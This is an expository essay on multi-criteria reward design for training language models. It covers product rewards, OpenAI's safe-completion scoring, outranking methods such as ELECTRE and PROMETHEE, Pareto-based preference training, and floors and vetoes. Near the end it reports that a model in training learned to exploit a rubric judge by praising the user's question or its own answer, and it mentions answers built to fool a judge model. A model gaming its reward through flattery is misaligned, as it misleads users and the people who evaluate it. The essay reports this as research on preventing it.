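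They compare an answer that has a 90 per cent chance of beating the reference on each of two criteria with one whose chances are 45 and 99 per cent. The two answers' raw Bradley-Terry scores add up to the same total, so training on those scores favours neither. The products of their chances are 0.81 and 0.45, and with a penalty weight of 1, training on the transformed scores raises the first answer's probability 1.8 times as much as the second's.

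The formula makes the strong assumption that the criteria are independent. If two criteria measure the same thing and an answer has a 50 per cent chance of passing, its chance of passing both is 50 per cent, but the formula gives 25. Overlapping criteria count twice here too. When Wang and colleagues trained a small model to be helpful and harmless, the transformed sum did better than the raw sum at every penalty strength, according to a separate evaluator model. The raw sum usually produced a model that fell short on either helpfulness or harmlessness.

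OpenAI later used a simpler product in training GPT-5, as Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025) explain in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*. Its earlier models learned either to answer a request fully or to refuse it, depending on the user's apparent intent. This made them easy to mislead. The o3 model refused one request for the details of an electrical circuit to ignite fireworks material, but answered a more technically worded request for the same information. The new method, safe-completion training, scores the answer itself:

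r = h × s

Here h is helpfulness and s is compliance with OpenAI's safety policy, both scored from 0 to 1. A serious violation gets an s of 0, and a borderline one gets a value between 0 and 1. Any gain in helpfulness is multiplied by s, so it adds nothing to the reward for a seriously unsafe answer.

Each unit of safety likewise adds only h to the reward. A bare refusal is safe but unhelpful, so a plain product would give it about the same reward as dangerous instructions. Yuan and colleagues avoid this by also counting indirect helpfulness, such as a clear explanation or a safe alternative. Suppose a dangerous answer has h = 1 and s = 0, a bare refusal has h = 0.1 and s = 1, and a refusal with good alternatives has h = 0.6 and s = 1. The product gives them rewards of 0, 0.1 and 0.6. An equally weighted sum would give them 0.5, 0.55 and 0.8, so the dangerous answer would score almost as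 high as the bare refusal.

Yuan and colleagues describe the aim as helpfulness within strict safety constraints, but the product still lets helpfulness make up for some loss of safety. A fully helpful answer with a minor violation (s = 0.8) earns a higher reward than a completely safe one with h = 0.7. The reward also cannot fall below zero, so a useless and harmful answer scores no worse than a useless but harmless one. The product therefore works better for requirements an answer must meet to earn any reward than for harms that should be penalized.

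The team tested the method on about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT users. One comparison used two versions of a model similar to o4-mini that differed only in their safety training. The safe-completion version was safer on dual-use prompts, which could serve either legitimate or harmful purposes, and about as safe on the rest. On openly malicious prompts, its safe answers scored more than a point higher for helpfulness on a scale from 1 to 4. That scale gives a bare refusal 1 and an answer with concrete alternatives 3, so it favors the kind of answer the model was trained to give.

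Outside reviewers, who didn't see OpenAI's policy, compared answers to 2,000 prompts, mostly about illegal or borderline illegal behaviour. They rated 90 per cent of the safe-completion version's answers safe, against 87 per cent for the refusal-trained version. They found the safe-completion answer more helpful in 53 per cent of comparisons and less helpful in 30 per cent. GPT-5 also did better than o3, though those two models differed in many other ways. Its safety score was 9 percentage points higher on dual-use prompts and 10 points higher on malicious ones. On 620 prompts related to biological weapons, 14.7 per cent of GPT-5's unsafe answers were moderately or highly harmful, compared with 42.7 per cent of o3's.

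Even the controlled comparison doesn't show how much of the improvement came from multiplying. The safe-completion version also learned from different example answers and earned credit for indirect help, and the team didn't train a version on the weighted sum of h and s. The results do show that a large developer could train a widely used model on the product of h and s.

### Groups that must be complete

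For items that a judge marks 1 or 0, the product and the minimum are the same rule: an answer gets 1 if it meets every item and 0 otherwise. Developers can apply this rule to separate groups of items, as ProRubric does, and add the groups' points:

R = Σ w_g × (product of cᵢ over the items i in group g)

Meeting one more item adds the group's whole weight w_g to the reward if the answer already meets all the others in the group, and adds nothing otherwise.

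The choice of groups can change which answer scores higher. Take the 20-item checklist for chest pain again, with two items on urgency, three on accuracy and 15 on completeness. The three groups have weights of 0.3, 0.3 and 0.4. The thorough answer that fails on urgency gets 0.7. The short answer that sends the patient to hospital gets 0.6, because covering five of the 15 completeness items now earns nothing. When completeness earned partial credit, the short answer won by 0.73 to 0.70. If the developer repeats the urgency items in all three groups, the thorough answer gets 0 and the short one still gets 0.6.

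Strict rules can also hinder training. GRPO learns only from differences in reward between the sampled answers, and a strict rule may give them all the same reward. Suppose an answer has a 50 per cent chance of meeting each item, independently of the others. If it must meet five items to earn anything, all eight sampled answers will fail 78 per cent of the time. With ten items, they will all fail 99 per cent of the time. Dividing the ten items into five pairs solves most of this problem, because the eight answers will then almost never all have the same total.

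*Policy Optimization with Multiple Verifiers via Pareto Rankings* (Yamashita, Taniguchi and colleagues, 2026) demonstrated the loss with a simple programming exercise. The program had to print "Fizz" for multiples of one number, "Buzz" for multiples of another and "FizzBuzz" for multiples of both. A small trainable model filled in the divisors and words, and 60 tests checked the completed program. With 3 and 5 as the target numbers, two of the roughly 5.5 million ways to fill the blanks were correct. When the model was rewarded only for passing all 60 tests, no run reached a 90 per cent chance of producing a correct program within 512,000 attempts.

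Rewarding the share of tests passed worked better, but it had the familiar fault of adding scores, which is that success on most tests can hide failure on one. It reached the 90 per cent target in three of five runs when the numbers were 3 and 5, and in one of five when they were 3 and 11. With 3 and 11, after 153,600 attempts, the programs passed 98 per cent of the tests on average but had a 0.03 per cent chance of passing the test for 33, the only multiple of both numbers in the range.

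On ordinary tasks, the strict reward often did about as well as partial credit. On MBPP, a set of short programming problems with three tests each, a small model solved 41.5 per cent after training with the strict reward and 42.5 per cent with partial credit. But when a model had to solve mathematics problems while following extra instructions, it gave fully satisfactory answers 22.6 per cent of the time with the strict reward and 30.7 per cent with partial credit. The strict reward's disadvantage seems to depend on how often the model already meets every requirement by chance.

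Yamashita and colleagues propose ranking answers without computing a total score. Their method, POLPO, ranks one answer above another only if it passes every test that the other passes and at least one more. It reached the target in every run of the programming exercise, after about 100,000 attempts, and also did best on MBPP (44.7 per cent) and the mathematics problems (33.8 per cent). But it leaves two answers unranked when each passes a test that the other fails. This happens with answers A and B in the chest-pain example, because A is better on urgency and B on the other two criteria. The model would not learn from this comparison alone which answer to prefer.

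## Outranking: comparing options in pairs without a total

In the late 1960s, analysts in France faced pairs like answers A and B. Bouyssou writes in *Outranking Methods* that they had found total scores difficult to use, because a total ranks every option against every other and so requires a detailed analysis of trade-offs. Bernard Roy developed an alternative called ELECTRE, which compares options two at a time and can leave a pair undecided. Analysts have since used such methods for nuclear waste in Belgium, hospitals in Canada, and water resources in France, Hungary and the United States.

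One option outranks another if there are enough reasons to call it at least as good and no strong reason to deny it. This means it must be at least as good on a large enough majority of the criteria and not too much worse on any of the rest.

### A vote with a veto

In ELECTRE I, the oldest and simplest version, the support for the claim that option a is at least as good as option b is called the concordance:

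c(a, b) = the sum of the weights wⱼ of all criteria on which sⱼ(a) ≥ sⱼ(b)

The weights add up to 1, and the analyst chooses how much concordance to require. Objections to the claim are called discordance. For any criterion that matters enough, the analyst sets a veto threshold, and a deficit that large or larger blocks the claim however much support it has.

In the chest-pain example, the usual weights are 0.3 for urgency, 0.3 for accuracy and 0.4 for completeness. Suppose the developer requires a concordance of 0.6 and sets a veto threshold of 50 points for urgency.

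| Claim | Concordance | Deficit on urgency | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| B is at least as good as A | 0.7 | 70 | The veto blocks it |
| A is at least as good as B | 0.3 | None | Too little support |

Neither answer outranks the other, so they are incomparable. This differs from a tie, in which each option outranks the other. The veto stops B from outranking A but adds no support for A, which still loses the vote on accuracy and completeness.

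ELECTRE I produces a shortlist on which no option outranks another, and every option left off is outranked by at least one on the list. Here the shortlist contains both answers. That works for a committee, which would have to discuss them, but a chatbot has to send the patient one of the two.

### Weights as votes

B gets the full 0.4 for completeness whether it leads by 60 points or by one, so the weights in this calculation are not exchange rates. Bouyssou notes that the exact weights don't matter as long as the same groups of criteria can win. With weights of 0.3, 0.3 and 0.4 and a required concordance of 0.6, any two criteria are enough and no single one is, so the extra weight on completeness has no effect. Moving 0.05 from completeness to urgency, which reversed the ranking under the weighted sum, changes nothing here.

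Rescaling a criterion doesn't change the votes either. When the developer rescaled urgency so that A got 100 and B got 0, the weighted sum put A ahead, but the concordance stayed at 0.7 for B and 0.3 for A. Only the veto threshold has to change with the scale, from 50 points to about 71.

This makes outranking useful for criteria that people can rank but not measure well, such as the beauty of a landscape. But ignoring the size of a lead also loses information that people may have. Imagine three answers to the chest-pain question:

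| Answer | Urgency | Accuracy | Completeness | Weighted total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 90 | 60 | 60 | 69 |
| Q | 50 | 70 | 80 | 68 |
| R | 10 | 80 | 100 | 67 |

Q outranks P by 0.7 to 0.3, since its 40-point deficit on urgency is too small to trigger a veto. R outranks Q in the same way. The weighted sum ranks all three in the opposite order because it takes into account the size of each drop in urgency. When deficits stay below the veto threshold, outranking can therefore protect an important criterion less well than a weighted sum would.

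### Thresholds for small differences

A one-point lead from an AI judge is probably noise, yet in ELECTRE I it earns a full vote. Later versions add two thresholds to each criterion. A deficit no larger than the indifference threshold, q, doesn't count against an option. A deficit of at least the preference threshold, p, counts fully. In between, the option keeps part of the criterion's weight:

share of the weight = (p − deficit) / (p − q)

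*Electre Methods* (Figueira, Greco and colleagues, 2010) gives an example with four equally weighted criteria scored from 0 to 10. Option 1 scores 9.5, 9.5, 8.1 and 5.4, and option 2 scores 8.3, 8.3, 7.3 and 8.5. The weighted sum puts option 1 ahead by 8.125 to 8.100, because its small leads on three criteria add up to slightly more than its large deficit on the fourth. Raising option 2's third score from 7.3 to 7.5 would reverse the order.

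With q = 1 and p = 2, option 1 has a concordance of 0.75, because it gets none of the weight on the fourth criterion, where its deficit is 3.1. Option 2 has a concordance of 0.90, because it gets 80 per cent of the weight on the first two criteria, where its deficits are 1.2, and all of the weight on the others. If the required concordance is 0.8, only option 2 outranks the other. If it is 0.7, each outranks the other and they tie, unless the fourth criterion has a veto threshold of 3, which stops option 1 from outranking option 2. Changing the 7.3 to 7.5 now makes no difference.

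The result still depends on small differences, though in other places. A deficit of 2.9 instead of 3.1 would not have triggered the all-or-nothing form of the veto. In the chest-pain example, if the developer treats accuracy differences of up to 10 points as noise, A no longer loses the vote on accuracy. Its concordance rises from 0.3 to exactly the required 0.6, and A outranks B. With an all-or-nothing cut-off at 9 points, the answers would remain incomparable.

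ELECTRE III makes the veto gradual as well. Discordance on a criterion is 0 up to the preference threshold, 1 from the veto threshold v onwards, and in between

d = (deficit − p) / (v − p)

The method combines support and objections into a credibility index:

credibility(a, b) = c(a, b) × Π (1 − dⱼ) / (1 − c(a, b))

The product includes only criteria whose discordance is greater than the concordance, so lower discordance has no effect. If urgency has a preference threshold of 20 and a veto threshold of 50, the claim that B outranks A has a credibility of 0. If B had scored 45 on urgency instead of 20, its discordance would be 0.83 and the credibility would be 0.7 × 0.17/0.3, or 0.39. At a score of 49, discordance would no longer exceed the concordance, and the credibility would be 0.7. Credibility therefore rises from 0 to 0.7 between scores of 40 and 49, which makes the veto gradual but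 steep.

### Choosing the numbers

Bouyssou suggests setting these numbers by asking about imaginary but realistic pairs. To find the weights, an analyst could show doctors two answers with moderate differences, the first better on urgency and accuracy and the second better on completeness. If the doctors judge the first at least as good as the second, but not the second at least as good as the first, urgency and accuracy together must have enough weight for the first to outrank the second, and completeness alone must not have enough for the reverse. Several such questions usually leave a range of possible weights, and the analyst checks whether the result holds across that range.

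To find a veto threshold for urgency, the analyst would ask doctors to compare two answers. The first has the best possible urgency score, and the second has the worst but scores better on everything else. If the doctors accept the second answer as at least as good, urgency needs no veto. If they refuse, the analyst narrows the urgency gap until they accept, and sets the threshold slightly above that gap. The acceptable gap may also vary along the scale. For example, doctors might tolerate a fall from 90 to 60 but not one from 40 to 10.

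These questions are easier to answer than a request for an exchange rate, but people may still find them hard. De Montis, De Toro and colleagues, in *Assessing the quality of different MCDA methods*, compared seven methods for environmental decisions on criteria such as transparency and public participation. The methods included ELECTRE III and multi-attribute utility theory, the family that contains the weighted sum. The study found that people often struggle to give credible thresholds for ELECTRE III, and that its results, presented as a graph of arrows between options, are hard to explain to a local community. Politicians often distrust a technique that they can't follow. The additive methods give a complete ranking that is easier to read, but depend on stronger assumptions about people's preferences.

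De Montis and colleagues also see an advantage in incomparable pairs, which can prompt people to discuss conflicts that a total would have hidden. A veto accounts for the fierce opposition that an option with one very bad result will probably meet.

Figueira and colleagues describe the weights and thresholds as something that analysts and decision makers construct together to explore a problem. Roy and his colleagues likewise don't think they have true values to be discovered. This view is reasonable when people will discuss the result. It is less helpful to a developer who needs one set of numbers for thousands of prompts, because two teams could choose different thresholds and neither could show that the other was wrong.

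### Cycles and changing shortlists

Majority votes can go round in circles, as the Marquis de Condorcet showed for elections in the 18th century. The same can happen with criteria:

| Answer | Urgency | Accuracy | Completeness |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 80 | 70 | 60 |
| Y | 70 | 60 | 80 |
| Z | 60 | 80 | 70 |

With the same weights and required concordance, X outranks Y with a concordance of 0.6, Y outranks Z with 0.7, and Z outranks X with 0.7, so the results form a cycle. No deficit is large enough for a veto. An indifference threshold of 10 points would turn all three results into ties, but the same cycle can occur when the gaps between scores are larger.

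Outranking can also produce rank reversals, even though the comparison between two options depends only on their own scores. The reversal arises when the method combines many comparisons into one result. If P and Q are the only answers, Q outranks P and the shortlist contains only Q. If R is added, it outranks Q, so Q leaves the shortlist. But R doesn't outrank P, because R scores 80 points lower on urgency, which triggers the veto. The new shortlist therefore contains P and R, although Q still outranks P.

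In *Study of ranking irregularities when evaluating alternatives by using some ELECTRE methods*, Wang (2007) looked for such irregularities in simulated problems and real cases and found "rather significant" rates in both. In a short note in the journal *Omega*, Figueira and Roy (2009) replied to a related article by Wang and Triantaphyllou. They accepted that the article identified some limitations of ELECTRE II and III but interpreted the results differently. Their side's general view is that the methods help people think about a decision rather than uncover a correct ranking. On that view, a change in the shortlist could be a useful sign that the options are hard to compare, provided somebody looks at the shortlist.

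### Sorting against fixed examples

One branch of the family, ELECTRE TRI, assigns each option to a category, such as "good" or "poor", by comparing it only with fixed profiles that mark the categories. Adding an option therefore can't change the category of the others.

*A Totally Non-Compensatory Multi-Criteria Method for Evaluating and Improving Level of Satisfaction* (Da Rocha and Costa, 2025) illustrates a simplified version of outranking with an imaginary hotel. Three guests rate different aspects of it from 1 to 5 and weight them, which gives eight ratings with a total weight of 64. Ratings of 3 or more have 35/64 of the weight, or 0.55. This is below the required 0.70, so the hotel doesn't qualify as "middle". It does qualify as "poor", because ratings of 2 or more have 54/64 of the weight. A weighted average of the same ratings is 2.92, which would place the hotel in the "middle"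 range of 2.5 to 3.5. The average is raised by two ratings of 5, but the test for "middle" considers only whether each rating is at least 3.

Da Rocha and Costa later applied the method to a survey of 19,240 passengers at 15 Brazilian airports. They criticise earlier studies for averaging people's ratings before applying an outranking method, because averaging lets good ratings offset bad ones. Similarly, if a developer averages 15 items from an AI checklist into one completeness score and then uses ELECTRE, high scores on some items can still offset low scores on others.

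Vetoes can have odd effects when options are sorted into categories. *A Theoretical Look at Ordinal Classification Methods* (Fernández, Navarro and Solares, 2021) describes an option that scores 1, 4, 4 and 7 on four equally weighted criteria. The typical options for the low, middle and high categories score 4, 7 and 10 respectively on every criterion, and only the fourth criterion has a veto, set at 3 points. The option is no better than the typical low one on three criteria, yet a sorting method called ELECTRE TRI-C places it in the middle category. The typical low option trails it by 3 points on the fourth criterion, so the veto prevents the method from treating the two as equivalent. Fernández and colleagues think the method should allow both low and middle as possible categories.

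### How PROMETHEE brings compensation back

PROMETHEE, another outranking method, also starts with pairs but ends with a score for each option. On each criterion, a preference function converts an option's lead over its rival, d, into a number from 0 to 1. A simple version is

P(d) = 0 if d ≤ 0, d/p if d is between 0 and p, and 1 if d ≥ p

The method weights these numbers and adds them up to get the preference for one option over another:

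π(a, b) = Σ wⱼPⱼ(sⱼ(a) − sⱼ(b))

An option's net flow is its average preference over the other options minus their average preference over it. With N options, it is

φ(a) = Σ (π(a, b) − π(b, a)) / (N − 1)

where the sum covers every other option b. The option with the highest net flow wins. For the two chest-pain answers, the preference function affects B's lead but not the winner:

| Full preference begins at | π(A, B) | π(B, A) | Net flow of B |
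|---|---|---|---|
| Any lead | 0.30 | 0.70 | 0.40 |
| 50 points | 0.30 | 0.46 | 0.16 |
| 100 points | 0.21 | 0.27 | 0.06 |

In the last row, no lead exceeds p, and the net flow is the weighted sum in another form. B's net flow of 0.06 is its six-point lead divided by 100. Whenever p is the same for every criterion and at least as large as every lead, an option's net flow is proportional to the difference between its weighted total and the average total in the set.

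A smaller p limits how much one criterion can contribute, including the penalty for a severe failure. With p = 50, B would lose no more by scoring 0 on urgency than by scoring 40. A veto has the opposite effect, because a large enough deficit on one criterion overrides all the others. PROMETHEE has no veto, so enough small advantages on other criteria can still make up for B's failure.

An option's net flow can also change when other options are added. Suppose any lead counts in full and the model writes two more answers, each scoring 50 on urgency, 60 on accuracy and 30 on completeness. A beats both on every criterion, while B loses to them on urgency. A's net flow rises from −0.40 to 0.53, and B's stays at 0.40. A now ranks first, although the comparison between A and B hasn't changed.

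The AI system ValuePilot uses PROMETHEE to choose actions that suit a person's values. Luo, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *ValuePilot*, had GPT-4 write everyday domestic scenarios with possible actions, and score the actions from −1 to 1 on values such as curiosity, safety and fairness. After automatic and human checks, they had 11,938 scenarios and 100,255 actions. They trained a network to predict these scores. ValuePilot combines the predicted scores with the importance a user gives each of six values, then ranks the actions by net flow.

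Luo and colleagues tested ValuePilot on 40 people, who each ranked the possible actions in 11 new scenarios. Its rankings were on average 73.16 per cent similar to people's own, compared with 69.23 per cent for GPT-5, the best of the language models they tried. It also matched people's first choice in 46.14 per cent of cases, compared with 38.01 per cent for GPT-5. Without the personal weights, ValuePilot's average similarity fell to 61.07 per cent.

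The study doesn't show that outranking helped, because its main comparisons don't include a version with a plain weighted sum. The two methods would probably give similar rankings, because ValuePilot's preference function is almost straight over the range it uses. The function is the logistic curve, σ(d), and a lead of d contributes σ(d) − σ(−d) to the net flow before weighting. Under the study's formulas, d can't exceed about 1.02, and even a lead that large counts only 8 per cent less than it would on a straight line. ValuePilot also ranks ready-made actions when a user has to choose, and doesn't use the net flow as a reward for training a language model.

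### From pairs to training

PROMETHEE's net flow is a single number, so it could serve as a reward, but it would bring back the compensation that outranking was meant to limit. ELECTRE's results don't convert faithfully into single scores. No set of scores can preserve the cycle above, because X would need a higher score than Y, Y a higher score than Z, and Z a higher score than X. Figueira and colleagues wrote in 2010 that no outranking method could score options convincingly. Figueira has since published a method for this purpose, Electre-Score (2022), but it can't preserve a cycle either.

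Incomparable pairs cause a similar problem, as Yamashita and colleagues show with three programs. Program F passes tests 1 and 2, G passes only test 3, and H passes only test 1. F is better than H, but neither can be compared with G. If a developer gave incomparable programs equal scores, F and H would both get the same score as G, even though F is better than H.

Preference-based training avoids this because it needs only pairs in which one answer is better. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), a common method of this kind, raises the probability of the better answer relative to the worse one. It uses only the pairs that the developer includes. Two methods from late 2026 select pairs by Pareto dominance, meaning that one answer is at least as good as the other on every criterion and better on at least one.

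### Recovering pairs that a filter discards

*GPDPO* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) used such pairs to improve on an earlier method, GD²PO. Like GDPO, GD²PO normalises each reward separately. It then ignores any answer that scores above the group's average on one reward and below it on another, because the two rewards conflict.

Xu and colleagues found that this filter discards useful answers. When they used two rewards to train a model to call software tools, 23.22 per cent of the discarded answers contained exactly the right calls. Whether an answer was discarded also depended on the rest of the group. When they compared the same answers with a group of 64 instead of 4, the outcome changed for 16.19 per cent of them. But 88.42 per cent of the discarded answers either dominated another answer in their group or were dominated by one.

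GPDPO adds these pairs back with an extra penalty:

penalty = −log σ(β(u(better) − u(worse)))

Here u measures how much more likely the model is to write an answer now than when it sampled that answer, averaged over the answer's tokens. The penalty shrinks as u for the better answer rises relative to u for the worse one. It has a weight of 0.1 alongside the ordinary training objective.

In a group containing only the chest-pain answers A and B, the filter would discard both, and neither dominates the other, so the model would learn nothing from the group. If the group also contained the useless answer C, GPDPO would train the model to prefer both A and B to C.

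Xu and colleagues trained two small Qwen3 models with rewards for correct tool calls and longer reasoning. Some runs also rewarded the right format. The table shows the percentage of correct answers on API-Bank, a test with 597 questions.

| Model and number of rewards | GRPO | GDPO | GD²PO | GPDPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7 billion parameters, two | 60.47 | 60.97 | 62.48 | 64.99 |
| 1.7 billion parameters, three | 59.80 | 61.14 | 62.48 | 63.32 |
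| 4 billion parameters, two | 64.82 | 65.49 | 64.66 | 66.00 |
| 4 billion parameters, three | 64.15 | 62.31 | 63.32 | 65.33 |

GPDPO did best every time, but its lead over the next-best method was as small as 3 questions and never more than 15, and each figure comes from a single run. A more informative test kept the extra penalty but chose the better answer in each pair by its total reward. The smaller model's accuracy with two rewards then fell from 64.99 to 61.81 per cent, lower than with no extra pairs. This suggests that the choice of pairs mattered, not just their number.

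### Learning from an incomplete ranking

POLPO, the method that Yamashita and colleagues proposed in November, uses only dominance and does not compute a total reward. The three programs above have six possible complete rankings, three of which put F above H. Training increases the combined probability of those three and leaves G's position open. With more programs, the method calculates the probability that all the known comparisons hold together.

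Two variants help separate the effect of the dominance pairs from that of the training formula. On MBPP, the small model solved 44.7 per cent of the problems with POLPO, and 42.00 per cent with the same formula but with programs ranked by the share of tests they passed. It solved 39.73 per cent when ordinary DPO used the dominance pairs one at a time, less than with GRPO and partial credit. With a 4-billion-parameter model, POLPO led the share-based version by only half a point.

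The pairs seem to matter more for prompts with several instructions. On IFM5, whose prompts contain one to five instructions each, a 4-billion-parameter model followed every instruction in 61.3 per cent of cases after training with POLPO and 61.0 per cent after ordinary DPO on the same pairs. The figure was 57.1 per cent with partial credit and 56.8 per cent with GDPO. These are averages over three runs. POLPO's advantage over partial credit was larger on prompts with five instructions, where it scored 26.2 per cent and partial credit scored 20.5 per cent.

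### What a veto would add

Both methods use the strictest case of outranking. Bouyssou points out that requiring a concordance of 1 gives exactly the dominance relation, because one option must then be at least as good as the other on every criterion. The weights stop mattering, any deficit blocks the claim that one option outranks the other, and cycles cannot occur. GPDPO is only partly an outranking method even in this sense, because its main objective still adds up the normalised rewards.

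Unanimity becomes rare as the number of criteria grows. Suppose two answers each have a 50 per cent chance of meeting any item on a checklist, with all outcomes independent. One answer dominates the other 59 per cent of the time with three items, but only 0.6 per cent of the time with 20. Real verdicts are correlated, so the figure would often be higher, but a long medical checklist could still leave most pairs unranked. Grouping the items into a few criteria would allow more pairs to be ranked, but it would also let success on one item offset failure on another in the same group.

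ELECTRE would also produce more pairs, since one option needs only a majority and no veto to outrank another. Apparently no one has published an example of a language model trained this way. Neither GPDPO nor POLPO has veto thresholds, and the closest earlier methods discussed in the two papers use dominance or totals.

A developer who tried it would first have to deal with cycles. POLPO's formula would fail on a cycle of three answers, because no complete ranking agrees with all three comparisons. DPO would still run, but three equally weighted pairs in a cycle would together push the answers towards equal scores.

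Training in small steps would weaken the veto. A model that starts by writing answers like P, which scores 90 for urgency, could learn to write answers like Q, which scores 50. Once it rarely wrote anything like P, it could learn to write answers like R, which scores 10. The veto would block R in a direct comparison with P, but that comparison would rarely come up. If every sampled answer tells the patient to wait until later in the week, none is far enough behind another on urgency to trigger a veto, so the most thorough one wins. A fixed minimum score for urgency would reject them all.

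## Floors, vetoes and pass-or-fail gates

A floor depends only on an answer's own score, whereas a veto depends on how far the answer falls behind a rival. If a developer sets a floor of 40 for urgency in the chest-pain example, an answer that scores 10 fails no matter what other answers the model has written.

A floor can also miss a large gap between two answers that a veto would catch. An answer that scores 55 on urgency and one that scores 95 both clear the floor, but a veto threshold of 30 points stops the first from outranking the second. If a floor rejects every option, a committee can look for better ones, and a chatbot can send a standard message telling the patient to call an ambulance. A training run has no such fallback, so the model learns nothing from that group of answers.

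Whether an answer clears a floor doesn't depend on the other answers unless the scores are rescaled first. The method in *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* gives no reward to an answer that fails an essential criterion, but it applies this floor after stretching each criterion's scores within the group of sampled answers. A threshold is meant to stop a group of failing answers from having their scores stretched to full credit.

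The floor is fixed for yes-or-no verdicts, but for graded scores it partly depends on the other answers. With a threshold of 0.5, if three answers score 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4 on an essential criterion, the formula turns those scores into 0, 0.25 and 0.5. The 0.5 counts as a partial success, and the method allows one partial success, so the best of the three failing answers can still earn a reward. If the answers instead score 0.8, 0.9 and 1.0, the formula gives 0.5, 0.75 and 1.0. An answer that scores 0.9 on two such criteria then has two partial successes and gets no reward.

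### When a pass mark works like a floor

Developers sometimes hope that a high pass mark on the total will make separate floors unnecessary. Let all scores run from 0 to 1, let the weights add up to 1, and call the pass mark T. An option that scores 0 on criterion k and 1 on everything else has a total of 1 − wₖ. It fails only if this is below T, which means

wₖ > 1 − T

At a pass mark of 0.8, a criterion therefore needs a weight above 0.2 for a zero on it to guarantee a fail. At most four criteria can have such a weight, because five would add up to more than 1. On a checklist with 20 equally weighted items, each item has a weight of 0.05, so the pass mark would have to be above 0.95 for a zero on any one of them to guarantee a fail. An answer would then fail for missing any item, even a reminder to drink water.

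The same reasoning gives the lowest score on criterion k that can still pass when all the other scores are perfect:

lowest passing score = 1 − (1 − T)/wₖ

A negative result means that even a zero can pass. For the chest-pain weights, on the scale from 0 to 100, the implied floors are:

| Pass mark | Urgency (weight 0.3) | Accuracy (weight 0.3) | Completeness (weight 0.4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 65 | None | None | 12.5 |
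| 80 | 33 | 33 | 50 |
| 90 | 67 | 67 | 75 |

Completeness has the highest floor at every pass mark because it has the largest weight. With a pass mark of 80, an answer with perfect accuracy and completeness but an urgency score of 40 passes with 82, but an answer with perfect accuracy and urgency and a completeness score of 40 fails with 76. Few doctors would choose those limits. Raising the urgency weight would raise its floor, but it would also make urgency count for more when comparing answers whose urgency scores are all acceptable.

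Many real checklists give even less protection. Mahmoud and colleagues found that criteria for being correct or avoiding something carried only 8.6 per cent of the weight. With that weighting, an answer that failed all of these criteria but met all the others would score 0.914, which would clear a pass mark of 0.9.

A developer who wants a floor should therefore set it separately. A separate floor doesn't correct a badly chosen pass mark, though. With a pass mark of 65 and a floor of 50 on urgency, for example, answers A and B both fail.

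### Rivers graded by their worst element

The European Union's Water Framework Directive of 2000 sets floors for rivers, lakes and coastal waters. Biologists assess groups such as fish, invertebrates, water plants and algae separately and place each in one of five classes, from high to bad. The worst result decides the biological class of the whole water body, a rule known as one-out-all-out. Similarly, a water body fails on chemical status if any listed pollutant exceeds its limit.

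The main argument for the one-out-all-out rule is that different organisms respond to different kinds of damage. A dam can remove migrating fish from a river without harming its algae, while fertiliser running off fields may affect the algae first. An average could therefore hide serious damage to one group of organisms when the others are healthy. The rule would put Langhans and Lienert's river, where fish were rated very bad, in the worst class instead of the middle.

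The rule is less useful for tracking progress. If a region spends ten years cleaning up its sewage and three of the four groups recover but the fish do not, the river stays in the same class. A planner who saw only the class might conclude that the money was wasted. Publishing the separate results alongside the overall class solves this problem without changing the rule.

Measurement error is harder to deal with. Biologists sample a river at a few places on a few days, so they will sometimes place a healthy group in too low a class. In an average, errors in opposite directions can cancel out, but under one-out-all-out a single downward error is enough to lower the result. A country that monitors more groups also gives each river more chances to fail, so it can get worse results for the same water.

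### Ten checks and four wrong rejections in ten

If each of n independent checks wrongly fails a good option with probability e, the chance that the option fails at least one of them is

1 − (1 − e)ⁿ

If a good response must pass ten checks, and each check independently has a 5 per cent chance of wrongly failing it, the chance that it is rejected is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40 per cent. With 20 checks, the chance is 64 per cent. To keep wrong rejections down to 5 per cent with ten checks, each check could wrongly fail a good response only about once in 200 times.

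Real errors are not fully independent, because an answer that is hard to judge on one criterion may well be hard to judge on the next. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* reports that a judge model trained to apply checklists with about three criteria per answer agreed with reference labels on 95.0 per cent of single criteria, but on all the criteria for only 87.3 per cent of answers. Independent errors would have given about 85 per cent. Before training, the judge was right on 71.7 per cent of criteria and fully right on 51.9 per cent of answers, compared with the 35 per cent expected if errors were independent. Assuming independence therefore overstates the problem, especially for a weak judge, but even the trained judge was noticeably less reliable on whole answers than on single criteria.

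One remedy is to let an option fail one check out of ten. This cuts wrong rejections from 40 to 9 per cent, but it also brings back compensation. An option that violates one criterion now passes 63 per cent of the time, even if the check on that criterion always catches the violation, because the option passes whenever it clears the other nine checks.

Checking every failure a second time is often better. If the second check is independent, a good option has a 0.25 per cent chance of failing both checks on any one criterion, and only 2.5 per cent of good options are wrongly rejected over ten criteria. However, more violations get through, because a check that catches 90 per cent of them catches only 81 per cent when it has to find each one twice. A second check also doesn't help if the judge has a fixed bias, since it will repeat the same mistake.

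Adding gates does little to stop an answer that wrongly passes the one check it should fail. When researchers tested the same judge model on answers designed to exploit its weaknesses, it gave undeserved credit in 18.0 per cent of cases. In that test, a program compared the extracted answer with the correct one wherever it could. Without the program, the figure rose to 21.2 per cent, although accuracy on ordinary answers stayed about the same.

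### Veto rewards in training

Several teams have built rules they call vetoes into training rewards, mostly to stop models from exploiting the judge. Most of these rules work like floors, because they depend on what an answer contains and not on how it compares with another answer.

Huang, Zhuang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Rubric Anchors*, trained an open model with 30 billion parameters on creative and emotional writing. In early runs, the model quickly learned to exploit particular criteria. The team examined answers with suspiciously high rewards and found that the model was praising the user's question at the start or praising its own answer. They wrote a rule that gives any answer with either kind of praise a score of zero, whatever its other merits.

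Huang and colleagues report that this prevented sudden jumps in reward and let them train for longer. The model's average on seven tests of writing, emotional understanding and instruction following rose from 65.29 before any of this training to 70.50 after it. That gain comes from the training as a whole, so it doesn't show how much the veto contributed.

Their rule would be too harsh for medical advice. An answer that began with "Good question" and then told the man with chest pain to call an ambulance would score zero, the same as one that told him to go to bed. A small penalty would suit flattery better, as long as it was large enough to cancel the points the judge wrongly awards for it.

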